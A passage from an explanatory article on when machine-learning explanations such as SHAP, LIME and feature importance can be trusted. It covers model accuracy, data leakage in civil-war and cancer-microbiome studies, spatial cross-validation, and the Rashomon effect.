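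Even the true curves leave out most of this relation. With inputs from −1 to 1, the product term accounts for about 87% of the variance of the best possible predictor, but none of the three curves shows it. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, prove that when inputs are independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves is the best additive summary of a model, so no other set of one-input curves would summarize the model better. The correct curve for $X_2$ shows that one more unit raises the outcome by 1 on average, but it raises the outcome by 6 when $X_1$ is −1 and lowers it by 4 when $X_1$ is 1.

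### SHAP values read as slopes

*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, by Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, provides evidence that business researchers often read explanations as findings about the world. It reviewed more than 700 business papers from 2018 to 2024 that cited SHAP or LIME, and identified 150 that had used at least one of them to explain a model. Of these, 91% used SHAP and 14% used LIME. In 63 of the 150 (42%), the researchers drew conclusions about the data, and another 15% used ambiguous wording. About three quarters of the 63 had appeared in leading journals. These papers typically concluded that a variable raises or lowers the outcome, that one variable matters more than another, or that a short list of variables matters most.

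To test such conclusions, Ragodos and colleagues simulated 5,000 loan applications with ten inputs. A linear score, with inputs measured in standard deviations, decided each application. Its coefficients were 5 for credit score, 3 for income, −0.75 for delinquent payments, 0.1 for being married, and zero for sex. They trained a neural network on 80% of the applications. On the rest, its accuracy was 0.86 and its AUC (the chance that it ranks a random approved applicant above a random rejected one) was 0.93. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

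One simulated applicant, John, is married, earns about $66,000 and has no delinquent payments. In his SHAP explanation, delinquencies have the largest positive value and marriage has the largest negative one. The paper presents this as a serious misinterpretation of the data, because the true score puts most weight on the credit score and counts marriage slightly in an applicant's favour.

The explanation's positive value for delinquencies is correct even though the coefficient is negative, because John has no delinquent payments and the average simulated applicant has 12. Applying the SHAP formula for linear models to the true score gives contributions of about +1.3 for delinquencies and about +2.6 for income. The network's explanation therefore wrongly placed delinquencies above income. It also wrongly gave marriage a negative value, when the correct value was +0.1.

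The paper's three measures of agreement compare explanations with the coefficients. Directionality is the share of cases in which an input's explanation has the same sign as its coefficient. Concordance is the rank correlation between the explanation's ordering of the inputs and the true ordering. Relevance is the share of the $k$ largest true effects that are among the explanation's top $k$. On 100 test applicants, SHAP did no better than random numbers on directionality and concordance, while LIME did clearly better.

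A perfect SHAP explanation of a perfect model would also have failed the test of directionality. In a linear model, an input's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between the input and its mean, so the SHAP value and the coefficient have the same sign only for applicants who are above average on that input. If the input is symmetrically distributed, reading SHAP values as slopes therefore gives the wrong sign for about half of applicants.

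The same objection applies to a larger test in the paper, on 100 simulated data sets with independent inputs and no noise. The models' test accuracies ranged from 0.82 to 0.99, but on data sets with more than 20 inputs, the share of SHAP values that matched the sign of the coefficient was usually slightly under half. Correct SHAP values would have scored about the same. LIME does estimate slopes, so its score of roughly one half is more of a problem. The default settings may be part of the reason, because on the loan data LIME was more accurate with a wider neighbourhood and more samples.

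Ragodos and colleagues corrected for the problem with SHAP by dividing each SHAP value by the input's distance from its mean. This raised the average concordance on the loan data from near 0 to about 0.6. They used the corrected values in all their later experiments, including the one most directly relevant to the caution.

### Networks of increasing accuracy

That experiment compares explanations of three networks, with AUCs of 0.60, 0.93 and 0.99. The weakest and the strongest started from the same random weights and differed only in how long they trained. As the AUC rose, both SHAP and LIME explanations moved closer to the truth on all three measures. On a second simulated data set, about direct marketing, higher accuracy again improved the ranking and the choice of top inputs but made no significant difference to the signs.

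A low AUC in this experiment means a large excess error. The noise in the loan score has a variance of 0.25, whereas the credit score alone contributes a variance of 25. By a rough calculation, the best possible predictor would classify about 98% of applicants correctly. The network with an accuracy of 0.86 was therefore well below the best possible accuracy, and the one with an AUC of 0.60 had learned very little. The result supports caution about explaining models that predict much less accurately than their inputs allow.

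Even at an AUC of 0.99, the explanations were imperfect, and some inputs had the wrong sign in many cases. Reading SHAP values as slopes cannot be the reason, because the correction accounts for that. But the correction may have added some error of its own, since dividing by the distance from the mean magnifies small mistakes for applicants who are close to average. The scoring is also strict for age and sex, the two inputs with almost no true effect. Their explanations count as correct only if they are less than 1% as large as that applicant's largest value, which is a hard standard for a network trained on 4,000 yes-or-no decisions to meet. Some of the inputs also overlap, because the credit score is calculated partly from the others. When the researchers made all the inputs independent, agreement improved overall.

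The quality of the explanations depended on the network's size as well as its accuracy. A network with two hidden units had nearly the same AUC as one with 100 (0.98 against 0.99), but its explanations were closer to the truth on several measures. According to the paper, a larger network can behave more erratically between data points with little effect on its predictions for real cases, but SHAP and LIME probe the model at those points. Averaging the explanations of ten networks also improved LIME's results but did not significantly improve SHAP's.

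Finally, Ragodos and colleagues tested their improved procedures on real mortgage applications from Boston. The procedures agreed better than the default ones with the coefficients of a published logistic regression, which served as the truth. This benchmark is open to Breiman's objection, because those coefficients describe a fitted model too. The loan simulation is much stronger evidence, though it uses the simplest kind of true relation. Ragodos and colleagues conclude that explanations can suggest hypotheses about data, which researchers should then test by other means.

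### Too few cases or too few inputs

In medicine, many researchers believe a model must be highly accurate before they can discuss which inputs matter. Lee, Baruzzo and colleagues (2024) disagree in *Validity of Feature Importance in Low-Performing Machine Learning for Tabular Biomedical Data*. They argue that a model can perform poorly for two reasons, only one of which makes the ranking of its inputs unreliable.

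They took random forests that worked well and made them worse in two ways. "Data cutting" repeatedly halved the number of cases, while "feature cutting" kept all the cases but removed inputs, starting with the most important. At each stage they trained forests on 100 resampled versions of the data, ranked the inputs by average importance, and compared the ranking with the one from the full data. They used the importance measure built into random forests, which adds up how much the splits on an input help to separate the classes.

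The three synthetic data sets each had 10,000 cases and 20 independent inputs, with weights proportional to the integers from 1 to 20. A case belonged to the positive class if its weighted sum exceeded a threshold, which differed between the data sets. With fewer cases, the ranking of the inputs changed slowly while the AUC stayed above about 0.8, and rapidly below that. With fewer inputs, the ranking had no clear connection to the AUC, and the remaining inputs kept nearly the same order even at an AUC of 0.6 to 0.7.

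Two of the forests show the difference. One had all 20 inputs but only 10 cases, and its AUC was 0.68. The other had all the cases but only 10 inputs, and its AUC was 0.62. In the forest with few cases, the importance values varied widely between resamples and the inputs were hard to tell apart. The forest with few inputs was slightly less accurate, but it separated most neighbouring inputs clearly.

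Excess error accounts for this. The 20 inputs together determine the class, so the best possible AUC is 1, and a forest with an AUC of 0.68 is far below it. The 10 weakest inputs account for only $385/2870$, or 13%, of the variance of the weighted sum (the sum of the squares from 1 to 10, divided by the sum from 1 to 20). If we treat the sums as normally distributed, the best possible AUC with those inputs is about 0.67. A forest with an AUC of 0.62 is close to that limit, so most of its error is unavoidable and does not distort the explanation.

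But why should the inputs that remain keep their order? Let $R$ be the total contribution of the removed inputs, $a_n$ the weight of input $n$ and $\mu$ the threshold. The probability of the positive class is then

$$P(Y=1 \mid x) = P\Bigl(R > \mu - \sum_{n} a_n x_n\Bigr),$$

where the sum runs over the remaining inputs. If $R$ is independent of them, this probability rises with the same weighted sum as before, so an input with twice the weight of another still has twice the weight. The best possible predictor has become much weaker, but it ranks the remaining inputs in the same order. (It cannot rank the missing ones, of course, and in these experiments those were the strongest. A scientist who took the top of the list for the main influence would have been badly mistaken.)

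### The sampling argument

Lee and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why losing cases does more harm. For inputs that are either 0 or 1, they ask what data are needed to discover that input $j$ has a larger weight than input $i$. Most cases don't help, because the other inputs already put the sum far above or below the threshold $\mu$. A case is informative only if the other inputs contribute between $\mu - a_j$ and $\mu - a_i$, so that adding $j$ without $i$ pushes the sum over the threshold but adding $i$ without $j$ does not. The data must include at least one such case with $j$ but not $i$, and one with $i$ but not $j$.

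Among $d$ cases in that narrow range, the chance of finding both kinds is

$$g_d = 1 - 2\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^d + \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^d.$$

The $3/4$ is the chance that a given case is not of one particular kind, and the last term corrects for double-counting the chance that both kinds are missing. For $d = 2$ the chance is 12.5%, and for $d = 10$ it is 89%.

The paper approximates the share of cases in the range by $a_j - a_i$, which is $1/210$ for neighbouring inputs when there are 20 inputs whose weights add up to 1. A sample of 200 then has about one case in the range on average, and the chance that it contains what is needed to separate two neighbours is about 5%. With 2,000 cases, the chance is about 82%. Both estimates are too low because the approximation spreads the sums evenly between 0 and 1, when most of them lie near the middle, but the chance does rise steeply with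 sample size. The formula does not include the number of inputs that the scientist has measured.

However, the argument is about whether the informative cases are present, not whether a model could recognise them. When inputs are missing, their contributions act as noise, and nobody can tell which cases lie in the narrow range. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their probability is therefore an upper limit.

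The effect of that noise is easy to calculate in a simpler version of the problem, where the scientist observes the weighted sum itself and fits a linear model to the 10 weakest inputs. With weights of 1 to 10, each estimated weight has a standard error of about $\sqrt{2485/n}$. With 10,000 cases the error is 0.5 and the order comes out nearly right, but with 200 cases it is 3.5 and the order is largely scrambled. If all 20 inputs were available, there would be no noise and no error. Missing inputs are therefore harmless to the ranking only if there are many cases, as there were in the synthetic data.

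### Six medical data sets

The results on real data were much less clear. Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment on six medical data sets of 198 to 1,569 cases, on conditions such as heart failure, diabetic eye disease and breast cancer. On all six, the ranking moved further from the original as the AUC fell, whether they removed inputs or cases. Removing inputs disturbed the ranking less than removing cases on three data sets, and more on the other three. Only two of the six differences were statistically significant. Removing inputs disturbed the ranking less for a heart abnormality, but more for inflammatory bowel disease.

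The researchers attribute this to dependence between the inputs. Without a strong input, others correlated with it take over its role and rise in the ranking, even if the model is as good as it can be. To test this, they deleted highly correlated inputs in stages and repeated the comparison on five of the data sets with four measures of stability. In 16 of the 20 combinations, deleting more correlated inputs shifted the comparison in favour of removing inputs. That supports their account, although the four measures overlap so much that the 16 results are far from independent. The small samples may be another reason, since a few hundred patients cannot make up for the noise from missing inputs as 10,000 cases can.

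They conclude that a ranking can be valid at low accuracy if the sample is large enough. The algebra of excess error and the synthetic data support this, but the real data neither confirm nor refute it. To apply it, a scientist also has to know whether the sample is large enough. Lee and colleagues suggest checking this by reducing the sample and seeing whether performance changes.

Their experiments are also limited because, on real data, they compare rankings with the one from the full data set rather than with a known truth. If the original forest was wrong, a ranking that stays the same is still wrong. *Feature Ranking in Predictive Models for Hospital-Acquired Acute Kidney Injury* points out that a method that always returned the same inputs would be perfectly stable. In that study, one ranking method was quite stable but its top 50 inputs predicted poorly, while the inputs chosen by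 gradient boosting predicted well but changed a good deal between samples.

### Accuracy and stability in other studies

*Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (Gan, Zikry and Allen, 2025), the largest later test, found no connection between accuracy and stability. Gan, Zikry and Allen split benchmark data sets at random 100 times, trained models on each split, and measured how much the ranking of the top inputs changed. The 14 importance measures included the coefficients of linear models, permutation importance and Shapley values. Within a data set, more accurate methods did not generally give more stable rankings, and no single method showed a significant association between accuracy and stability across data sets. On one genetic data set, permutation importance in a random forest was very stable, while every other method was very unstable.

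This conflicts with the simulations less than it seems to. The methods were about equally accurate on most of the data sets, which would make an association hard to detect, whereas the loan simulation compared AUCs from 0.60 to 0.99 on a single problem. An exception in the results of Gan and colleagues also fits the pattern of too few cases. On data about vitamin production in bacteria, with 71 cases and 4,088 inputs, neural networks scored close to zero on both accuracy and stability. Gan and colleagues also acknowledge that stability is only a stand-in for truth.

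Other results that appear to separate explanation quality from accuracy are about how explanations relate to the model. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) found that the quality of SHAP and LIME explanations depended less on the model's predictive performance than on how complicated its decision boundaries were. Quality there mainly means that the explanation is faithful to the model and changes little when the input does, so explanations of a useless model can score well on both.

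*Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio* (2026) introduces an importance measure and reports that its ranking stayed nearly the same when the researchers cut the training data substantially, although the models' accuracy fell. The measure may pick up associations that are already visible in a small sample, or it may be insensitive to what the model has learned, and stability alone is not enough to tell which.

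Some researchers have looked for a level of accuracy above which explanations become usable. Lyu, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Consistent Interpretation*, studied models that help to run large computer systems and found more consistent explanations when the AUC was above 0.75. In the synthetic data of Lee and colleagues, rankings began to break down at a similar AUC, 0.8. But neither figure can serve as a general threshold, because the best possible AUC differs so much between problems. A cut-off of 0.75 would reject the forest with 10 weak inputs, even though it predicted almost as well as any model could from those inputs. It would also accept the loan network that gave John's marriage the wrong sign, which had an AUC of 0.93.

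## High test scores from leaked or irrelevant inputs

A poor test score is a reason to distrust a model's explanation, but a good score is less informative because something in the data or the test may have inflated it. Leakage is information that reaches the model in training or testing but would not be available in real use. It raises the test score without improving the model's predictions of the phenomenon, and a faithful explanation of the model then describes the leaked information.

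Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 papers that had found leakage in a total of 294 studies across 17 fields. Kapoor and Narayanan consider 294 a lower bound, partly because most of the 22 papers had checked only the text of the studies, not their code or data.

Several checks that catch ordinary overfitting do not catch leakage. Let $m_L$ be the best possible predictor for the leaky data, which is the average outcome for each input in the data as the researcher prepared them. If the training and test data contain the same leak, a low test error shows that the model $f$ is close to $m_L$, but not that it is close to $m$. The explanation may then be about right for $m_L$ and entirely wrong for $m$, and a better algorithm will only describe the artefact more accurately. Refitting the model gives stable results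 because every refit uses the same leaky data. Permutation importance on the test data stays high because the test data also contain the leak.

### How information leaks

One common mistake is to prepare the data before splitting them into training and test sets. Suppose a researcher has 50 patients and 1,000 measurements, all unrelated to the outcome. The strongest chance correlation with the outcome will typically be about 0.45. If she chooses that measurement using all 50 patients and then sets ten aside for testing, the correlation will on average be about as strong in the ten as in the other forty, and her model will seem to predict outcomes in new patients. If she had chosen the measurement using only the forty, the average correlation in the ten would have been zero.

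Duplicates can also raise a model's test accuracy, even when its inputs don't predict the outcome. Say the outcome is a coin toss, but 40% of the test cases have an exact copy in the training data. A model that memorises its training cases gets all the copies right and half of the rest, for an accuracy of 70%. Shuffling an input stops the model from matching the copies, so its accuracy falls and the input appears important. Near-duplicates can have the same effect. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study meant to predict gene mutations in new patients from tissue images, but its test set contained other images of patients from the training set.

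Finally, an input may encode the outcome. In another of their examples, a model predicted high blood pressure from inputs that included whether the patient took drugs for it. Any good explanation method would rank such an input highly, but nobody would learn from this what leads to the condition.

### Civil war and agricultural exports

Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Random Forest with Logistic Regression for Predicting Class-Imbalanced Civil War Onset*, used a random forest to predict in which countries and years a civil war would begin. Their main data set had 115 onsets in 7,140 country-years. They compared the forest with logistic regressions based on earlier studies by Fearon and Laitin, Collier and Hoeffler, and Hegre and Sambanis. On separate data from after 2000, the forest had an AUC of 0.94, while the three regressions had 0.69, 0.90 and 0.83. The forest's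 most important input was agricultural exports as a share of the economy, which a reader could easily take as a clue to why wars start.

The researchers used software to fill in many missing values by estimating each from the other columns, including the outcome. The software processed the training and test data together. Kapoor and Narayanan show in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), the preprint of their paper, that over 95% of the values in the test data were missing and that 70 of the 90 inputs had no values there at all. Most of the test data therefore consisted of estimates based partly on whether a war began.

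Kapoor and Narayanan repeated the test with an imputation model fitted only to the training data. The forest's AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.64. The regressions' AUCs also fell, to 0.54, 0.57 and 0.68, so the best regression now did slightly better than the forest.

The same leak affected the explanation. About half the values for agricultural exports were missing from the main data set. The recorded values for countries at war and at peace overlapped a great deal, but the values that the software filled in separated the two groups completely, with the peaceful cases in a narrow band. A random forest can isolate such a band, but a logistic regression can only move its prediction in one direction as an input increases. This helps explain both the forest's large lead and the high rank of agricultural exports. The ranking is therefore poor evidence that agricultural exports matter to civil war, though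 they may still be relevant.

Kapoor and Narayanan also reproduced the effect in a simulation with one input and 2,000 cases. They deleted some of the input's values and filled them in by the same method, using the training and test data together. The more values they deleted, the more accurate the forest appeared to be, although deleting data cannot make an outcome easier to predict.

This leak remained after an earlier round of criticism. In *Seeing the Forest through the Trees* (2018), Muchlinski and colleagues admitted that two figures were wrong and that they had posted the wrong code for the test on later years. They rebuilt that test, stood by their findings, and noted that one critic, Yu Wang, had reproduced the forest's AUC of 0.91 from the main data set. But Wang had used the same filled-in data, so the replication had the same leak. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected Wang's own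 analysis, the forest's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.78.

Of the 12 papers on predicting civil war whose code could be checked, four had leakage, and these were the only four that claimed complex models outperformed logistic regression. None of the errors was visible in the text of the papers.

One of the four, by Kaufman and colleagues (2019), had inputs that encoded the outcome, including other researchers' records of when civil wars began and the estimated duration of the war, which is blank unless a war has begun. Removing or lagging such inputs, along with some smaller corrections, lowered the best model's accuracy only from 99.0% to 97.5%. A rule that repeats the previous year's outcome also gets 97.5%. The explanation would probably change far more than the score, because a model that has the duration of a war can predict whether there is one with little other information. A small drop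 in accuracy after a correction therefore doesn't show that the original explanation was nearly right.

### Microbes that were not in the tumours

The most prominent case is a cancer study by Poore and colleagues (2020), who looked for microbial DNA in 17,625 samples from patients with 33 types of cancer. They trained models to tell each cancer from all the others by its microbes, and most of these models were 95% to 100% accurate. They reported a distinctive microbial signature for 32 of the 33 types, and the models' weights indicated which microbes made up each one. They also suggested that doctors might diagnose cancer from microbial DNA in blood.

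In *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023) describe how the models' explanations made them suspicious. Many of the models relied on microbes never reported in humans, including species from the ocean and from extreme environments. The researchers write that this did not by itself invalidate the findings, but it led them to re-examine the data, where they found two major errors.

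The first error was in the counts. Most DNA in a tumour sample is human, and the original team had removed only the fragments that matched the human genome in an earlier, imperfect comparison. In the three cancers that Gihawi and colleagues examined, this left an average of 1.4 to 3.3 million human fragments per sample. The original team then matched the remaining fragments against a database of microbial genomes, many of which contained stretches of mislabelled human DNA. The database did not include the human genome, so human fragments that matched these stretches counted as bacteria. In bladder cancer, the original team reported an average of 560,000 *Streptococcus* fragments per sample, while Gihawi and colleagues found an average of 36 using a cleaner database.

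The second error was leakage. To remove differences between batches of samples, the original team converted the raw counts into normalised values, and this step gave many cancer types distinctive values even where the raw counts were all zero. For example, all 79 samples of one adrenal cancer had a raw count of zero for a virus called *Hepandensovirus*. After normalisation, 71 of them had the value 3.078874655, and only 77 of the other samples had a value that low. A model could therefore identify 90% of these cancers from that number. *Hepandensovirus* had the highest weight in one of the models for this cancer, although only one sample in the study contained any trace of it.

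As a control, Gihawi and colleagues then selected 66 microbes and 12,803 tumours for which every raw count was zero. These zeros contain no information about cancer type, so a classifier trained on them should have an AUC of 0.5. They replaced the zeros with the original team's normalised values and ran that team's code. The resulting models correctly identified a median of 94% of the tumours of each type, and 14 of the 32 models had an AUC at least as high as in the original study. Gihawi and colleagues did not report how well models perform on corrected counts, but the experiment shows that normalisation alone could produce scores close to the published ones.

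They could not determine exactly where the normalisation went wrong, and other researchers have disputed what such values mean. According to Salzberg (2025), in *Reply to Austin and Korem*, Austin and Korem had argued that normalisation can legitimately link a rare microbe to a disease. This can happen because many normalisations express each count relative to the rest of the sample. Suppose two samples have counts of (0, 10, 1000) and (0, 10, 10) for three microbes. A common method adds 1 to each count, takes logarithms and subtracts their average within the sample. The first microbe, which is absent from both samples, then has a value of −3.1 in the first sample and −1.6 in the second, because the samples really differ in the third microbe.

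Salzberg, one of the researchers behind the 2023 reanalysis, replied that Austin and Korem had misstated its argument, which rested on two specific errors, not on a general objection to such values. Even if the normalised zeros did carry real information, it would be about other microbes, and an explanation that singled out *Hepandensovirus* would still mislead anyone who took it as a finding about tumours.

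The journal retracted the study in June 2024 because of these criticisms, according to a correction by Pentimalli, Krstic-Demonacos and colleagues (2025) to their own paper, which had cited it. By then, more than a dozen other studies had used the retracted study's data, including one that predicted breast cancer survival partly from a microbe that lives in deep-sea hydrothermal vents. The review *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer* reports that a follow-on paper about prognosis and drug response was retracted in 2025. A larger reanalysis, *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples*, covered 5,734 samples from 25 cancers and again found that the earlier counts were often more than 1,000 times too high.

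The original team defends its broader conclusion in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* and points to an independent set of samples that it regards as confirmation. *The new microbiome on the block* also reviews laboratory evidence for microbes in at least a few types of tumour. An invalid model is not evidence for or against the claim it was supposed to support.

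### Maps from paintings and portraits

A model can also get a high test score from inputs unrelated to the phenomenon, even if nobody made a mistake preparing the data. This happens easily with maps, because nearby places tend to be alike.

Wadoux, Samuel-Rosa and colleagues (2019), in *A note on knowledge discovery and machine learning in digital soil mapping*, showed that a model can score well on test data with irrelevant inputs, in this case photographs of soil scientists. They cropped a map of soil organic carbon to the shape of the ancient continent Pangaea and laid 41 portraits over it, so that every location had 41 brightness values. They trained a random forest to predict carbon from these values at 500 random locations and tested it at 1,000 others. The concordance between predicted and true values, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.67 at the test locations. According to the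 paper, this is similar to the accuracy of existing soil maps made with machine learning. It was also slightly higher than the 0.65 on the calibration data, so there was no sign of overfitting.

In the forest's importance ranking, the portrait of Alex McBratney came first, with a score more than four times that of the lowest-ranked portrait, and Charles Darwin's was in the top 20. The chart looked like any other importance ranking, and few readers would have questioned it if it had listed rainfall, slope and vegetation.

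The portraits work because they contain smooth patches of light and dark. The brightness value from one portrait gives little information about where a location is, but the combination of all 41 values is close to unique, and neighbouring locations have similar combinations. The forest can use these combinations much as it would use map coordinates, predicting for each new location roughly the carbon level of the training locations around it. This may have been easier because the carbon values came from a map that was itself produced by machine learning, and such a map is probably smoother than measurements from real soil.

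*Paintings predict the distribution of species* (Fourcade, Besnard and Secondi, 2018), an earlier and larger study in ecology, found the same problem. It modelled where 509 European species live, once from real climate and terrain data and once from paintings laid over the map. Most of the models based on paintings rated as good by the usual measures, and some scored higher than the models based on real data.

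These experiments show how high a model can score without any relevant input, not that climate is irrelevant to where species live. If the paintings gave an AUC of 0.90 and the climate data 0.92 (invented figures), the 0.92 would be very weak evidence that the model had captured how climate affects the species.

Nonsense inputs can therefore serve as a control, but only if they share whatever property might be inflating the score. Random numbers with no spatial pattern would have scored badly in both studies and wrongly reassured the researchers. Shuffling the outcomes among locations would have misled them too, because it destroys the resemblance between neighbours. To detect errors in data preparation, the control has to go through the same preparation as the real inputs, as the table of zeros did in the cancer study. Shuffling the cancer labels after normalisation would have made the models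 score badly, as they should, and left the leak hidden.

### Splitting by group, place or time

In ordinary cross-validation, a researcher randomly divides the cases into, say, ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set. Because the division is random, almost every test location has training locations close by, and almost every patient with several images has some in both the training and test sets. A model that matches test cases to nearby locations or to images from the same patient therefore scores well in every round.

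The remedy is to keep related cases on the same side of the split. This can mean keeping all of a patient's images or all of a region's data together, or training the model on earlier years and testing it on later ones. For the same reason, a model that detects pneumonia in X-rays should be tested on images from hospitals that supplied none of its training data. Fourcade, Besnard and Secondi tried splits with different degrees of spatial separation. On average, the scores distinguished the real inputs from the paintings better when the split tested transfer to other areas. They recommend judging such models only by their ability to transfer to distant areas, and interpreting even those scores with great caution.

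Kapoor and Narayanan used Wang's civil-war data to compare random cross-validation with a split by time. They first corrected the leak while keeping random cross-validation, then trained the same models on the years before 1988 and tested them on the rest. The AUCs were as follows.

| Model | With the leak | Corrected, random split | Corrected, split by time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Fearon and Laitin | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
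| Logistic regression, Collier and Hoeffler | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Logistic regression, Hegre and Sambanis | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Random forest, Muchlinski and colleagues | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| AdaBoost | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

Splitting the data by time lowered the AUC of the three flexible models by 0.05 or 0.06 and barely changed that of the regressions. The regression based on Hegre and Sambanis then had the highest AUC of the six models. But correcting the leak affected the flexible models much more than changing the split did. A different split cannot fix data that already contain the outcome. The cancer samples would have kept their artificial values under any split, and a war's duration shows that the war occurred, whatever the country or decade.

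### When a regional split is too harsh

Critics of splitting by region object that it can make a good map look bad. If the test locations are a simple random sample of the mapped region, their average error is an unbiased estimate of the map's average error, however strongly neighbouring locations resemble each other. Wadoux and colleagues sampled their test locations this way, so the concordance of 0.67 was a sound measure of their map, which was fairly accurate even though it was made from portraits.

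A small calculation shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose that the correlation between the soil at two places $h$ kilometres apart is $e^{-h/50}$, and that a model predicts each place from its nearest training site and nothing else. The share of the variance that it can predict is the square of the correlation,

$$R^2 = e^{-2h/50}.$$

If the sites are scattered evenly and most places are about 5 km from one, the R² is 82%, and a random split gives about the same figure. Holding out whole blocks, so that the nearest training site is typically 25 km away, gives an R² of 37%. That is far too pessimistic for a map of the sampled region, where 82% is the right figure. In a region 150 km away, the true R² is close to zero, so even the blocked test is too optimistic.

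The random split can also overestimate performance within the sampled region. If the sites come in clusters 5 km apart, but most of the region is 25 km from any of them, a random split will still give about 82%, when 37% would be closer to the truth.

A held-out region or period may also differ from the training data in ways unrelated to leakage. A model that has correctly learned how soil varies across lowlands may fail in the mountains because its training data included nothing like them. Muchlinski and colleagues made a similar objection when critics split the civil-war data at 1989. They argued that this was a particularly bad place to split because the pattern of civil wars changed unusually sharply when the Cold War ended. That change may partly explain the losses in the last column of the table, where the split falls at almost the same point.

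Kapoor and Narayanan's definition of leakage helps settle the disagreement. They count dependence between training and test data as leakage unless the scientific claim is about cases with the same dependence. A claim about a soil map's accuracy within the sampled region falls under this exception, so a random sample of test locations is appropriate. The claim that soil carbon depends on rainfall is not limited to places near measured sites, so a random split gives it little support.

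Neighbouring sites alone gave an R² of 82% in the calculation above, so a scientist who reached 82% with rainfall and slope would have no reason to think that either input had contributed. The regional split is a stricter test of whether they did, but neighbours still account for 37% of the variance at a distance of 25 km. To support a finding about rainfall, the model would have to do clearly better than portraits do under the same split.

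## Equally accurate models with different explanations

Clean data and a fair test may still not settle which explanation is right, because two models can predict almost equally well while relying on different inputs. This happens most easily when inputs carry nearly the same information, as with two variables in Breiman's hepatitis data, either of which could replace the other.

### Two nearly identical inputs

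Take again two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99. Let the outcome be $Y = x_1 + \text{noise}$, where the noise has variance 1. The best possible predictor is $x_1$ itself, with a mean squared error of 1. A model that predicts $x_2$ instead has an error of

$$E[(Y-x_2)^2] = 1 + E[(x_1-x_2)^2] = 1 + (2 - 2\times 0.99) = 1.02.$$

This model's error is only 2% higher than that of the best possible predictor, but it reverses the importance ranking. Shuffling $x_2$ raises this model's error from 1.02 to 3, and shuffling $x_1$ has no effect. For the best possible predictor, shuffling $x_1$ raises the error from 1 to 3, and shuffling $x_2$ has no effect. A small excess error guarantees a nearly correct permutation importance only if the inputs are independent.

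A large enough test set would distinguish the two models. The difference between their squared errors averages 0.02 per case, with a standard deviation of about 0.28, so it takes about 800 test cases for the average difference to reach two standard errors. Many scientific data sets are smaller than that. Small data sets also make training less reliable. With 200 training cases, ordinary least squares gives $x_2$ the larger coefficient about one time in six.

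### The Rashomon set and model class reliance

Breiman called this situation the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. Fisher and colleagues made the idea precise by choosing a class of models $\mathcal{F}$ and a reference model, and defining the Rashomon set $\mathcal{R}(\epsilon)$ as every model in the class whose expected error is at most $\epsilon$ above the reference model's. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest permutation importance of an input over that set. Importance is measured as a ratio, so 1 means no reliance. If the highest value is low, no good model in the class relies much on the input, and if the lowest value is high, every good model relies on it heavily.

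For the example, take all linear models $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, with $x_1$ as the reference and $\epsilon = 0.02$. A model belongs to the set if

$$(b_1-1)^2 + b_2^2 + 1.98\,(b_1-1)\,b_2 \le 0.02.$$

This is a long, thin ellipse. The coefficient $b_1$ can be anywhere from about 0 to 2, as long as $b_2$ keeps the sum of the two close to 1. Fisher and colleagues' formula for linear models gives the importance of $x_1$ as

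$$MR_1 = 1 + \frac{2b_1(1 - 0.99\,b_2)}{\text{error of the model}}.$$

The extremes come from two models with the same error.

| Model | Error | Importance of $x_1$ | Importance of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ (best possible) | 1.00 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| $x_2$ | 1.02 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| $2x_1 - x_2$ | 1.02 | 8.8 | 2.9 |

Model class reliance therefore ranges from 1.0 to 8.8 for $x_1$ and from 1.0 to 2.9 for $x_2$. A model within the 2% tolerance may ignore the only input that matters, or rely on it far more than the best possible predictor does.

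Both ranges depend on the choice of tolerance and model class, which the data don't determine. With a tolerance of 0.005, every linear model in the set ranks $x_1$ first, but at 0.006 some rank $x_2$ first. If the class excludes models with negative coefficients, the top of the range for $x_1$ drops from 8.8 to 3.2.

### Models that match on the test set

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models with similar test performance. Their paper, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, was an early demonstration that this happens across many kinds of model.

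One of their examples is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the number of days $D$ that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so the case counts determine only that difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with 10 infectious days fits as well as 1.2 per day with one infectious day, since both give growth of 0.2 per day. But by the usual formula, about 30% of the population would be infected at the peak in the first case and 1.5% in the second. The software's arbitrary starting values determine which fit it returns, and therefore how infectious a scientist relying on that fit would conclude the disease is.

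The same team trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Their accuracy on the standard test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a classifier's accuracy on the standard test did not predict its accuracy on the pixelated images. The team also built 1,000 genetic models of pressure inside the eye, each using a different selection of variants from clusters of nearly interchangeable ones. The models performed similarly on British test subjects but varied much more on other subjects, and the rank correlation between their performance on the two groups was only 0.135.

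These experiments compared predictions, not explanations. But classifiers that respond so differently to pixelation must depend on different features of the image, and the ordinary test did not detect this.

### Disagreement across seeds and model families

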